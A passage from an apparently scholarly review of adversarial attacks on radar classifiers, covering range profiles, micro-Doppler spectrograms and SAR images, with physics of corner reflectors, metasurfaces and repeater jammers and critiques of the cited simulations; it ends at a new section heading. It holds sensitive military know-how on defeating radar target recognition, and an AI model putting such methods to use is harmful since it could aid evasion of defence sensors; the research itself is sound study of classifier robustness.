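A range profile changes quickly with the aspect angle. One cell usually contains several reflecting points, whose echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on tiny differences in distance. For two points 10 metres apart across the line of sight and a radar wavelength of 3 cm, turning the target by 0.04 degrees changes the difference between the two distances by about 7.5 mm, or 15 mm out and back. That is half a wavelength, enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. After a turn of just under one degree, one point has moved 15 cm relative to the other and falls into a different cell. The profile also slides along the recording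 window when the target moves or the window opens slightly earlier, and its height varies with the target's distance. A perturbation has to remain effective under all these changes, which a useful classifier must already tolerate.

### Changing the profile cell by cell

Gao and colleagues credit Yuan, Wan and Chen (2019) with the first attack on a range-profile classifier. Yuan's team modified FGSM to make the perturbation less sensitive to errors in its position and amplitude. In one example, a network labelled an Antonov An-26 transport as a Yakovlev Yak-42 airliner.

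The broadest early study is *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020). It introduces four algorithms, two of which compute a perturbation for a single profile. One of these uses a binary search to cause any wrong label, and the other takes repeated steps towards a chosen label. The third algorithm combines several such perturbations into a universal one, and the fourth scales up a single perturbation to make a targeted universal one. In white-box and black-box tests, the perturbations degraded classification more than random noise did, and the universal ones transferred. Huang and colleagues describe their data as real radar measurements, but according to Gao and colleagues, the profiles were reconstructed from MSTAR, so the targets were again its ground vehicles.

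Attacks that change every cell take little computation but are hard to turn into a radar signal. In another 2022 paper, Du and colleagues, who also developed Fast C&W, used an evolutionary search to find the cells where a change would affect the classifier most, and proposed that a deception jammer place false echoes there. With this attack, the network mistook the An-26 for a Cessna business jet. Gao and colleagues consider the attack easier to carry out physically, but object that it ignores changes in aspect. At the time, they knew of no defence designed for range profiles. Shen, Chen and Zhong, in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, propose a lightweight defence for a small convolutional network.

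### One nanosecond late

With a bandwidth of 1 GHz, a false echo that arrives 1 nanosecond late lands one cell away from where the attacker wanted it. Suppose *g*ₙ is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to cell *n*, and FGSM has changed each cell by *ε* in the direction of the gradient's sign. To a first approximation, the loss rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_n g_n \operatorname{sign}(g_n) = \varepsilon \sum_n |g_n|$$

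If the whole perturbation arrives one cell late, the change becomes

$$\varepsilon \sum_n g_n \operatorname{sign}(g_{n-1})$$

No term in the first sum is negative, but a term in the second is positive only if the gradients of two neighbouring cells have the same sign. If the signs of neighbours are unrelated, the terms in the second sum mostly cancel and the late perturbation has about as much effect as random noise. If the signs alternate from cell to cell, it helps the classifier. The late perturbation keeps most of its effect only if the gradient varies slowly along the profile.

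The difficulty of the timing depends on where the jammer is. If it is on the target, its distance from the target's reflecting points barely changes, so the main concern is the stability of its electronics. If it is elsewhere, it must track the target, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second crosses a 15 cm cell in 0.6 milliseconds. A repeater jammer also cannot retransmit a pulse before receiving it, so its false echoes appear farther away than the jammer itself unless it predicts the next pulse.

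Lowering a cell's value is harder still. Echoes add as waves before the radar takes their magnitude, so a false echo of amplitude *b* in a cell where the target returns amplitude *a* can produce anything from |*a* − *b*| to *a* + *b*. To lower the value, the attacker has to control the phase of the false echo, and at a carrier frequency of 10 GHz a full cycle lasts only 0.1 nanoseconds. Adding a peak to an empty cell doesn't require this precision. A perturbation that raises some cells and lowers others, as FGSM's does, is therefore much less realistic than one that only adds peaks.

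*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (Guesmi and Alouani, 2022) provides the best measurements of the timing problem. Guesmi and Alouani spent three months recording echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus with a short-range 3–4 GHz radar. A small convolutional network classified 99.3% of the 294 test echoes correctly. They then ran a digital-input test, adding white-box perturbations to the recordings in software and counting every wrong label as a success.

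With the perturbation's amplitude limited to 0.002, PGD succeeded on 87% of the echoes when the perturbation was aligned with the echo and on 1% when it was randomly delayed. The delays could be as long as the whole recording, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a one-nanosecond delay. The network receives 660 samples of the echo, nearly eight per 15 cm range cell, rather than one number per cell. If these samples record the wave itself and not just its envelope, a delay of one sample is about half a cycle and would nearly reverse the perturbation.

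Guesmi and Alouani's remedy is to compute one perturbation for all echoes and average over many random delays, assuming that the attacker transmits it in a continuous loop. With an amplitude limit of 0.05, this shift-tolerant perturbation had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than an ordinary universal one when both arrived at random times. A filter that passed only the radar's own band weakened it, so they confined the perturbation to that band, and its success rate then reached 84%. With an amplitude limit of 0.02, the computed signal succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 17% for white noise of the same magnitude.

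A shift-tolerant perturbation therefore recovers most of the effect, but it needs much more power. Its limit of 0.05 is 25 times the 0.002 at which the aligned attack succeeded on 87% of echoes, an increase of about 28 dB. Much of this increase comes from not knowing the echo in advance, since even a perfectly aligned universal perturbation needed a limit of 0.02 to reach 89%.

### Simulated false echoes

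Ordinary jamming already causes trouble for range-profile classifiers. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) observes that target echoes, jamming and noise add together in the profile, while most recognition methods assume a clean or only mildly corrupted target. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a jammer that records slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back, which seriously distorts the profile. This jamming requires no model of the classifier, so a study of adversarial false echoes needs ordinary false echoes of the same power as a control.

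Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, simulate the transmitter in more detail, but their victim is a network that identifies the type of jamming, not the target. The simulated jammer transmits a signal *x* made up of several copies of the radar pulse. Each copy has its own delay, strength and phase, and pulse compression turns it into a false target. The attacker adds a small perturbation *δ* to this signal so that the network misidentifies the jamming. To make the perturbation survive transmission, the attack maximises the average loss of a surrogate model over random distortions *T*:

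$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation, and the distortions used here are time shifts, phase rotations and noise. The attack also cuts the signal into segments and works on each one separately, so that the perturbation depends less on how one surrogate relates distant parts of the signal. Xing and colleagues tested 72 surrogate-victim pairings among nine networks and report an average black-box success rate 10.36% above the best competing attack.

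The default time shift is at most 2% of a segment, far less than the random delays in Guesmi and Alouani's experiment. Xing and colleagues also simulated the radar's matched filter and found that the false targets kept their full strength and that the background noise rose too little to upset the radar's detection threshold. The jammer's deception would therefore survive the perturbation, but this is little evidence about attacks on range profiles, because the victim network receives the signal before pulse compression. The matched filter amplifies whatever resembles the radar pulse and suppresses the rest, so a perturbation that leaves the false targets intact and barely raises the noise would probably leave little trace in a range profile.

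### Micro-Doppler signatures of people

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024, first presented in 2022), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues studied how reliably neural networks recognise human activities from radar. They used a public set of 1,752 recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking or falling. They trained two convolutional networks, A and B, on half of the recordings and tested them on a quarter. The usual input was a Doppler-time spectrogram of 128 by 128 points, with the real and imaginary parts as separate channels.

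They compared small shifts in time, such as might occur if the recording started a little earlier or later, with white-box PGD perturbations. For the shifts, they tried up to 20 steps of about 4 or 8 milliseconds each and kept the worst result for each recording. They also tested perturbations computed on the other network, and repeated everything with a different input, the cadence-velocity diagram. This diagram is the magnitude of a Fourier transform along the time axis and records how often each velocity recurs, as in the rhythm of a walk. The table gives the networks' accuracy after standard training.

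| Input and network | Unchanged | Worst time shift | PGD | PGD from the other network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doppler-time, A | 86% | 76% | 0% | 39% |
| Doppler-time, B | 89% | 77% | 0% | 41% |
| Cadence-velocity, A | 88% | 85% | 58% | 85% |
| Cadence-velocity, B | 85% | 86% | 27% | 79% |

A harmless shift in time lowers the Doppler-time networks' accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and PGD lowers it to zero. Czerkawski and colleagues attribute both failures to features peculiar to the training data. The comparison is uneven, though, because PGD can adjust 32,768 numbers, while the time shift has only 21 possible values. Sensitivity to random noise does not explain the collapse under PGD, since the researchers had trained the networks with noise as strong as the signal.

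The perturbations transferred well between the two networks, but both had been trained on the same recordings, which makes transfer easier. Perturbations from networks trained on time-shifted copies of the recordings transferred even better, cutting accuracy to about 25%. Training a surrogate to tolerate natural variation may therefore make it more useful to an attacker.

The classifier appeared much more robust with the cadence-velocity diagram, probably because the diagram discards the phase that determines when each movement occurs. However, PGD limits how much each input value can change, so if the two representations have different numerical scales, the same limit does not allow equally strong attacks. Some of the apparent robustness could come from that difference in scale.

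Simple Doppler shifts also caused errors in both networks. When the experimenters took a spectrogram of someone picking up an object and shifted it away from zero velocity, both networks classified it as walking with very high confidence. Causing this error requires no gradient, and a transmitter can produce a Doppler shift far more easily than PGD's pattern.

### From an edited spectrogram back to a signal

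PGD can change each point in a spectrogram independently, but any change to the radar signal itself affects several columns at once. Software computes a spectrogram by cutting the signal into short windows and taking a Fourier transform of each. Czerkawski and colleagues use windows of 64 samples that overlap by 48, so each window adds 16 new samples and each sample contributes to four windows. Before resizing, the spectrogram therefore holds at least four times as many numbers as the signal, and most combinations of those numbers do not correspond to any signal. If an attacker changes one column and leaves its neighbours alone, the overlapping windows imply conflicting values for the samples they share.

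The attacker can at best find the signal whose spectrogram is closest to the edited one. If the spectrogram contains four times as many numbers as the signal, this keeps on average only about a quarter of a random edit's energy. An optimised edit could keep more or less, but what remains may no longer fool the classifier.

Many classifiers receive only the magnitude of the spectrogram, so an attacker who perturbs it must also find phases that make the overlapping windows agree in order to recover a signal. Iterative algorithms can search for such phases, but an exact solution may not exist. The attacker can avoid this problem by computing the perturbation on the raw signal and backpropagating through the spectrogram calculation.

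A valid signal may still be one that no body or rotor could produce. Arms and legs are attached to a torso and speed up and slow down smoothly, so they produce continuous curves in the spectrogram. A rotor's blades repeat their pattern with every turn. A bright spot that appears at high velocity for one instant would require a limb that appears and then vanishes. A transmitter can produce a wider range of signals, but its signal has to add to the real echo at the right time and strength.

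Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, change the transmitted waveform instead of editing the spectrogram. The target receiver monitors people through the reflections of a Wi-Fi signal sent by the attacker's transmitter. The transmitter rotates the phase of successive frames to imitate motion, which adds a false Doppler shift to every reflection. In one version the false shift is constant, and in the other it changes randomly from frame to frame and smears the spectrogram.

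In simulations, a convolutional network had to identify which of five combinations of one or two pedestrians or cyclists was present. It was correct in 88.5% of cases without the attack and in fewer than 10% with random shifts. The constant shift was slightly less effective. Guessing would be correct in about 20% of cases, so the attack must have pushed the network systematically towards wrong answers.

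This is a simulated-physics test, but the signal is not strictly an adversarial perturbation, because Loupa and colleagues do not compute it from the classifier. It is closer to deliberate obfuscation, and they suggest using it to protect people from unauthorised monitoring. The false phase is the same on every path, so a receiver that also picks up the signal directly from the transmitter might be able to measure the false phase there and remove it from the reflections.

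## Simulated reflectors and jammers against SAR

An attacker on the ground can alter a SAR image by placing a metal object next to a vehicle, where the radar will record its echo, but cannot set individual pixel values. Since about 2021, several groups have restricted their attacks on SAR classifiers to changes that such an object could produce. They choose the object's properties, compute the echo it would return and add it to an image of the vehicle. All the experiments in this section are simulated-physics tests, since nobody has yet published a flight trial. How far the results apply to a real radar depends mostly on what each simulation leaves out.

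### The scattering-centre model

MSTAR's radar used a wavelength of about 3 cm. A vehicle is much larger than that, so its echo is approximately the sum of separate echoes from corners, edges and curved surfaces. The attributed scattering centre model describes each of these scatterers with seven parameters. Peng and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, write the echo of scatterer *i* at frequency *f* and aspect angle *φ* as

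$$E_i(f,\phi)=A_i\left(j\tfrac{f}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i} e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\phi+y_i\sin\phi)}\;\operatorname{sinc}\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f}{c}L_i\sin(\phi-\bar\phi_i)\right) e^{-2\pi f\gamma_i\sin\phi}$$

where *f*_c is the radar's centre frequency, *c* the speed of light and *j* the imaginary unit.

*A* is the overall strength of the echo. The next factor describes how the strength changes with frequency, and its exponent *α* depends on the shape: 1 for a corner made of flat plates, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere and −1 for diffraction at a sharp tip. MSTAR's frequencies stay within 3% of 9.6 GHz, so even an exponent of 1 changes the strength by at most 3%.

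The first exponential contains the position, with *x* measured along the line of sight and *y* across it. The wave travels out and back, so its phase changes by 4π*f*/*c* radians for every metre of distance. The phase changes with frequency at a rate proportional to *x*, and with angle, as the radar moves, at a rate proportional to *y*. A Fourier transform converts these two rates into a position in the image.

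The sinc factor accounts for the scatterer's length *L*. A long straight edge, or a corner made of two plates, reflects strongly only when the radar is nearly head-on to it, at an angle close to *φ̄*. This range of angles narrows as *L* increases. If *L* is zero, the factor equals 1 and the scatterer appears as a point. The last exponential, with the parameter *γ*, makes the reflection from such point-like scatterers depend slightly on angle.

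To turn the parameters into an image, the simulation adds up the echoes of all the scatterers at each frequency in the radar's band and each viewing angle (the angles span about 2.9 degrees for MSTAR). It resamples the result on a rectangular grid, applies a window that weakens the side lobes around bright points, and takes a two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform. Because the band and the span of angles are limited, even a perfect point spreads over several pixels.

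### How SMGAA chooses its scatterers

The scattering model guided adversarial attack (SMGAA) adds up to *N* scatterers to an image *x* and searches for the parameters **Θ** that raise the classifier's loss most:

$$\max_{\Theta}\; L\big(F(x+I(\Theta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_{\min}\le\theta_i\le\theta_{\max},\;\; i=1,\dots,N$$

Here *I*(**Θ**) is the simulated image of the scatterers, *F* is the classifier and *y* is the true label. The limits keep each parameter in a plausible range. Since the simulation is differentiable, the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each scatterer's position, strength or length.

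Following the gradient alone works poorly, because a small move may lower the loss even when a much better position exists on the other side of the vehicle. SMGAA therefore starts with 100 random sets of scatterers, all on the vehicle or in its radar shadow. In each round, it changes every set in the direction of the gradient's sign, by a random step whose average size adapts to the steps that have worked so far. It keeps every change that raises the loss and about half of those that do not, which helps it escape poor positions. The search ends when the classifier's confidence in the true class falls below 10%, or after a fixed number of rounds. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

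Peng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 MSTAR images, 100 per class, that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. One scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of the images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. With three scatterers, the rates ranged from 74.8% for MobileNetV2 to 93.0% for AlexNet. In the transfer tests, where the attacker computed the three scatterers on a different network, the average success rate was 25.7%.

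The scatterers withstand ordinary image processing better than most pixel-by-pixel perturbations. After a Gaussian blur, the fooling rate with three scatterers fell from 87.2% to 70.4%, while PGD's fell from 53.8% to 12.1% and that of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 99.8% to 0.2%. A perturbation can also survive filtering without being physically realistic. An earlier attack by the same group, which manipulates speckle and does not model any object, still had a fooling rate of 83.4% after the blur.

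In one of two smaller tests on 100 images, Peng and colleagues allowed only one type of scatterer at a time. Elongated types fooled the networks on 57.5% of the images on average, 35.1 percentage points more than point-like types, because they change more pixels. A three-plate corner reflector is point-like, so the main success rates probably overstate what one to three ordinary corner reflectors would achieve.

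The other test allowed a scatterer to be slightly brighter than the vehicle. An extra 0.5 dB, or 6% in amplitude, raised the average fooling rate with one scatterer from 45.6% to 69.0%, and 1.5 dB raised it to 79.3%. Processing software often divides a SAR image by its brightest pixel, so one very bright object darkens the rest of the image. Part of the increase may come from this rescaling, which a designer could avoid with a fixed brightness scale.

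SMGAA also simplifies how echoes combine. It adds the magnitude of the scatterers' image to that of the original image, which Peng and colleagues justify by the linearity of the Fourier transform. But only the complex images add linearly, before the processor takes their magnitudes. The vehicle's echo and the scatterer's can reinforce or cancel each other, as in a range profile. The error is small in a dark part of the image and large on a bright part of the vehicle.

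### Scatterers in the radar shadow

SMGAA often places its scatterers in the dark parts of the image. Peng and colleagues mapped the most vulnerable positions and found them mainly in the shadowed parts of the vehicle and the ground, and along the vehicle's sides. With one scatterer, the average fooling rate was 45.6% when the starting position was on the vehicle or in its shadow, and 20.9% when it was elsewhere on the ground. The shadow's outline shows the vehicle's shape, which may explain why a bright spot there would confuse a classifier.

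A real reflector in the shadow would not produce that bright spot, because the vehicle blocks the radar's pulses and a reflector that receives no pulse returns no echo. With the radar 15 degrees above the horizontal, as in the MSTAR test images, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow that extends about 9 metres behind it. Lemeire and colleagues therefore object that SMGAA's results are not guaranteed to be physically realizable. An attacker could raise a reflector on a pole until the radar's pulses reach it, but the shadow simulation does not model such an object.

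Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, respond by allowing scatterers only on the vehicle. They give two further reasons for this rule: the shadow moves when the radar looks from another direction, and scatterers attached to a vehicle can travel with it. Their On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) uses the same scattering-centre model but adds a positioning score to the loss. For a scatterer at position *p* and vehicle pixels *q*_j, the score is

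$$S(p)=\min\Big(\sum_j e^{-\|p-q_j\|^2/2\sigma^2},\; S_{\max}\Big)$$

With a small *σ*, the sum is large on the vehicle and drops steeply outside it. The cap *S*_max makes the score the same everywhere on the vehicle. If a step takes the scatterer off the vehicle, the score falls below the cap, and its gradient moves the scatterer back.

Ye and colleagues attacked nine classifiers with 100 MSTAR images and report much higher success rates for OTSA than for SMGAA. The comparison favours OTSA, though, because SMGAA's search was not restricted to the vehicle, and they deleted any SMGAA scatterers that were off the vehicle before counting its successes. A fairer baseline would apply that restriction from the start of the search.

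Moving the scatterers onto the vehicle removes the shadow problem but makes two other simplifications more serious. Adding magnitudes is least accurate there, because the vehicle's own echoes are strongest. The scattering model is also two-dimensional, so it ignores height. A radar looking down from 15 degrees above the horizontal records a reflector on a roof 2.5 metres high as about 0.7 metres closer than one on the ground below it. This shift is more than two of MSTAR's resolution cells, and Peng and colleagues found that errors along the line of sight weaken the attack more than errors across it. Ye and colleagues plan to use a three-dimensional model in future work.

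### Changing the vehicle's surface

An attacker could also change how strongly parts of the vehicle reflect. *SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with RaySAR, an open-source program that traces radar rays as they bounce off a three-dimensional model. The surfaces of its car, jeep and van models are made of triangles, each with a scattering coefficient between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the incoming wave it scatters back.

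The attack starts from the position and brightness of each point that produces the image. It adjusts the brightnesses by gradient steps until the classifier mislabels the image, while penalising large changes and leaving out the points that matter least. It then finds the triangle that produced each remaining point and searches for the scattering coefficient that brings the point closest to its desired brightness. Finally, RaySAR renders the altered vehicle.

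The attack becomes less effective in the last two stages, where a physical surface has to produce it. Before those stages, when the attack could set each point separately, the average fooling rate over six networks was 99.0% for the car and 77.1% for the jeep. With altered surfaces, it was 97.9% for the car and 67.0% for the jeep. One triangle can contribute several points, and they cannot all have the brightness the attack requires. The attack worked best on the car because its model has the most triangles and they are fairly small.

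Luo and colleagues suggest using absorbing materials to lower a triangle's scattering coefficient and corner reflectors to raise it. Corner reflectors match the simulated change poorly because they return most of the wave towards the radar, while a brighter triangle scatters it diffusely. The attack also changes many spread-out triangles, and Luo and colleagues list grouping them together as future work.

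A bigger problem for the fooling rates is that Luo and colleagues trained the networks on their three simulated vehicles together with ten classes of measured MSTAR images. The networks could therefore learn to recognise the car, jeep and van partly by how RaySAR renders them, and an attack may exploit features of the simulator that no real vehicle has. Transfer also varied widely between networks. Before the mapping to surfaces, perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled SqueezeNet on 72.7% of the images but ShuffleNetV2 on only 3.8%.

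Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, from the same laboratory, skip the detour through image points. They change the surface directly, render the image again and estimate the gradient from the difference in the loss. In their attack, each triangle's reflection and scattering coefficients move some way towards those of the surrounding ground:

$$F_{\text{adv}}=\big(1-(\alpha+\delta)\big)\,F_{\text{vehicle}}+(\alpha+\delta)\,F_{\text{ground}}$$

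*α* is a random starting value and *δ* is the change the attack makes. When *α* + *δ* reaches 1, the triangle reflects like the ground. Cui and colleagues report that the attack is over 30% more effective than digital attacks against convolutional networks and over 13% more effective against transformers.

A computed pattern that reduces a vehicle's radar echo is close to ordinary radar camouflage. A coating that makes the whole vehicle as dark as the grass would defeat both the classifier and a human analyst, and designing it would require no knowledge of the network. To show that the computed pattern matters, an experiment would need to compare it with a uniform coating that reduces the echo by the same amount.

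### The brightness of a corner reflector

Most proposals for real attacks use a trihedral corner reflector, which has three plates that meet like the inside corner of a box. A wave that enters it can bounce off all three plates and return in the direction it came from. The reflector therefore stays bright over a wide range of viewing angles, whereas a flat plate is bright only when it faces the radar almost directly.

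Engineers state the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the area that would have to intercept the radar's power and scatter it equally in all directions to return the same echo. For a trihedral with square plates of side *a*, the peak value follows from two facts. Looking straight into the corner, along what engineers call the boresight, the radar sees a hexagon with an area of √3*a*². Every ray that enters this hexagon and makes three bounces travels the same distance, so all parts of the returning wave are in phase. An area *A* that reflects in phase towards the radar has a cross-section of 4π*A*²/*λ*², where *λ* is the wavelength. This gives

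$$\sigma=\frac{4\pi(\sqrt{3}\,a^2)^2}{\lambda^2}=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is 3.12 cm. For sides of 30 cm, the size that Lemeire and colleagues use, the cross-section is

$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi\times 0.3^4}{0.0312^2}\approx 313\ \text{m}^2$$

The hexagon covers only 0.16 m², but a smooth metal sphere would need a diameter of about 20 metres to return an equally strong echo. If the surrounding grass has a radar cross-section of 0.1 m² per square metre, the reflector is about 35,000 times (45 dB) as bright as a 30 cm square of grass.

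The perturbation in SMGAA is small in area but bright. Its three scatterers put 99% of their energy into an average of 96 of the 7,744 pixels that the smallest network receives, and a detector that searches for unusually strong points might well find them. A reflector's brightness also depends heavily on its size. Its cross-section grows with the fourth power of the side length *a*, so a reflector with 15 cm sides has a cross-section of only about 20 m², one sixteenth that of a reflector with 30 cm sides.

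### SAIPAS

SMGAA and OTSA compute their scatterers for one image taken from a known direction, but an attacker who bolts reflectors to a vehicle may not know the direction from which the radar will image it. Lemeire and colleagues address this case with SAIPAS, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. In their main experiment, the attacker knows the classifier and the radar's specifications but not the aspect angle, and succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label.

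The attack uses four trihedral reflectors on or near the vehicle. Each is visible over about 90 degrees of azimuth, the compass direction of the radar, so four reflectors facing 90 degrees apart cover the full circle. The search can change two position coordinates and an upward tilt for each reflector, plus one rotation shared by all four, for a total of thirteen parameters.

The simulation models each reflector with physical optics, a method that approximates the electric current a radar wave causes in a metal surface and then computes the wave that current sends back. It adds up the waves from fifteen paths, three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. For paths with several bounces, it treats the earlier plates as mirrors to work out which part of the last plate receives the wave. The reflector model dates from 1995 and, according to Lemeire and colleagues, agrees closely with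 real measurements. In this model, the reflector brightens and fades as the radar's direction changes.

The simulated echo then goes through the same kind of processing as a real one. The simulated radar moves along a straight path and transmits chirps, which are pulses whose frequency rises steadily. The simulation delays each echo by the pulse's round-trip travel time and keeps the horizontally polarised part. It then removes the carrier frequency and focuses the data with the range-Doppler algorithm, which Lemeire and colleagues say also produced MSTAR's images. Finally, it adds the focused image of the reflectors to an MSTAR image of the vehicle.

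The vehicles in MSTAR images are not perfectly centred, so a reflector at a fixed pixel would move relative to the vehicle from one image to the next. To correct for this, Lemeire and colleagues rotate the images of each vehicle to a common direction and average them to estimate its outline as a rectangle. They then fit this rectangle to every image and place the reflectors relative to it.

SAIPAS looks for one arrangement that works from many directions by averaging the loss over *N* views:

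$$\max_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\Big(f\big(O(S,\theta_n,\phi_n)+O(\tilde S(\Theta),\theta_n,\phi_n)\big),\,y\Big)$$

*S* is the original scene, *S̃* the set of reflectors and *O* the imaging process for a radar at incidence angle *θ*_n and azimuth *φ*_n. The training views are about 10 degrees of azimuth apart, and the remaining images are the test set. A genetic algorithm searches for reflector arrangements separately for each class of vehicle, repeatedly combining and altering the best ones found so far. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

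The table shows fooling rates against AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR. Lemeire and colleagues count only images the network classified correctly before the attack, and average the rates over the ten classes.

| Arrangement | What the attacker knows about the direction | Fooling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reflectors | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors | Nothing | 82.2% |
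| Four reflectors, random positions and tilts | Nothing | 7.4% |
| One reflector | Direction to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One reflector | Exact direction | 99.2% |

The random arrangement is the most useful control in this group of studies. If any four bright reflectors could confuse the network, it would have done much better than 7.4%. But Lemeire and colleagues randomised the tilts as well as the positions, so some reflectors probably pointed too high or too low and returned weak echoes. Differences in brightness may therefore explain some of the gap between 7.4% and 69.1%. A stricter control would keep the optimised tilts and randomise only the positions.

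Knowing the direction evidently helps a great deal, but the 99.2% is not comparable with the other rates because the attack in that experiment computed a position for a single image and then tested it on the same image. Earlier attacks on SAR images reached their high rates in the same way. Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank SAIPAS against those attacks, since a less realistic simulation can easily produce a higher fooling rate.

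When the attacker does not know the classifier, the results depend on the surrogate, the network used to design the attack. Reflectors arranged to fool AConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of the images, a higher rate than against AConvNet itself. Reflectors designed with the other surrogates were usually less effective against unknown networks, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest for all of them to fool. All five networks were trained on MSTAR images of the same ten vehicles, so these tests do not show how well the attack works against a classifier trained on different data.

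The test of unknown directions is also limited mostly to unknown azimuth. MSTAR covers all azimuths, but for seven of the ten classes it contains only views from 15 and 17 degrees above the horizontal. Only three classes have views from 30 and 45 degrees. Some of the test images had also been used to train the classifier, because Lemeire and colleagues needed views from closely spaced directions.

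The simulation does not model waves bouncing between the reflectors and the vehicle, although metal surfaces close together produce such echoes. It also never lets the vehicle block a reflector, so the objection to SMGAA partly applies to SAIPAS as well. For example, a reflector that faces north but stands south of the vehicle would be hidden from a radar in the north at a low angle, yet the simulation shows it at full brightness. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and note that a reflector at a computed position may obstruct a hatch, a moving part or a sensor.

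The reflector's assumed brightness is also uncertain. MSTAR's pixel values have no absolute scale, so Lemeire and colleagues set the reflector's peak to half the value of a typical vehicle's brightest pixel, measured from the direction in which the vehicle is brightest. The reflector has a cross-section of 313 m², so the vehicle's brightest point would have a cross-section of about 1,250 m² if pixel values represent amplitude, or 626 m² if they represent power. If real vehicles are dimmer than this, the attacker could use smaller reflectors. Measuring one vehicle and one reflector with the same radar would resolve the uncertainty.

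An attacker would also have to position and point each reflector accurately. SAIPAS assumes that both are done without error and that the radar follows its planned flight path exactly. Reflectors on the ground stop working as intended when the vehicle drives away, and the attacker has to set them up again at its next position.

### Switched surfaces and jammers

Unlike a corner reflector, which returns the same kind of echo to every pulse, a metasurface (a thin sheet of many small electrical elements) can change its reflection while the radar is collecting data. Lemeire and colleagues describe two simulated attacks that use metasurfaces. SAR-PeGA, by Xia, Liu and Li (2023), covers the target with a surface that changes the phase of its echo, and searches for the sequence of changes whose image comes closest to a universal perturbation. MIGAA, by Xie and colleagues (2024), places switched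 surfaces around the target and maximises the classifier's loss.

A switched surface works because SAR locates an object by the way its echo's phase changes during the flight. Suppose the surface reverses the phase of its echo and then restores it, *f*_m times per second, spending equal time in each state. The ordinary echo then averages out, and copies appear on both sides of the surface's true position. The two strongest copies each have 2/π, or 64%, of the original amplitude. Their distance from the true position along the radar's flight path is

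$$\Delta y=\frac{\lambda R f_m}{2v}$$

for a radar at distance *R* and speed *v*. For the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulate, 5 km away and flying at 50 metres per second, one switching cycle per second moves the copies by 1.6 metres. To move them nearer to or farther from the radar instead, the surface has to switch within each pulse, and the distance depends on how fast the chirp's frequency rises. With the same radar, a shift of 1.3 metres needs a million cycles per second.

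The copies come in regular rows, so a surface with this simple switching pattern cannot place a bright spot wherever the classifier is weak. More complicated patterns allow more control, but only within the range of images the surface can produce. SAR-PeGA's approach carries the additional risk that the image closest to a successful perturbation will no longer fool the classifier. An attacker faces the same problem when turning an edited spectrogram back into a radar signal.

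A repeater jammer is more flexible because it can set the delay, phase and strength of each pulse it returns. To imitate a point 5 metres to one side of itself, it has to adjust the phase continuously as the radar's direction changes. If it overestimates the rate at which the direction changes by 10%, the false point appears half a metre too far from the jammer. As with range profiles, its delays have to be accurate to about a nanosecond. Cui and colleagues mention earlier work that combines adversarial attacks with this kind of two-dimensional modulation, but object that it still starts from a single fixed image.

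Making part of an image darker is again much harder than adding a bright point. Absorbing material can do it without any knowledge of the radar's timing, but only where someone has applied it. A jammer would have to transmit an inverted copy of the vehicle's own echo so that the two cancel. With equal amplitudes and a phase error *ε*, the remaining amplitude is

$$2\left|\sin(\varepsilon/2)\right|$$

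times the original. An error of 10 degrees leaves 17% of the echo. At 60 degrees the jammer achieves nothing, and beyond that it makes the vehicle brighter. At 9.6 GHz, 60 degrees corresponds to 17 picoseconds, or to moving the jammer 2.6 mm along the line of sight. A vehicle also consists of many scatterers whose relative phases change during the radar's flight, and the jammer would have to follow all those it wants to cancel. A simulation that multiplies a patch of the image by a number below 1 assumes that someone has solved this problem.

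The table compares what each method requires, apart from a surrogate or the classifier itself.

| Method | Radar's position | Waveform | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMGAA or OTSA scatterers | Exact viewing direction | Centre frequency and bandwidth, for the simulation | None |
| SAIPAS reflectors | Approximate distance, but no azimuth | Detailed specifications, for the simulation | None |
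| Altered surfaces | Viewing directions for the simulation | Image resolution and other settings | None |
| Switched metasurface | Distance and speed | Wavelength, and the chirp's rate if switching within pulses | Fast switching has to restart with each pulse |
| Repeater jammer adding bright points | Changing direction throughout the flight | Recorded from the radar | About a nanosecond |
| Repeater jammer cancelling echoes | Distances accurate to a few millimetres | Recorded from the radar | A few picoseconds |

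How hard it is to meet these requirements depends on the platform carrying the radar. An attacker who can calculate a satellite's viewing direction in advance may need only one well-placed reflector. A surveillance aircraft or drone can approach from any side and change course during the recording, which favours reflectors that cover all horizontal directions. An unexpected turn also makes jamming harder, because it changes the phase that every false echo must have.

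## Simulated radio channels and modulation recognition

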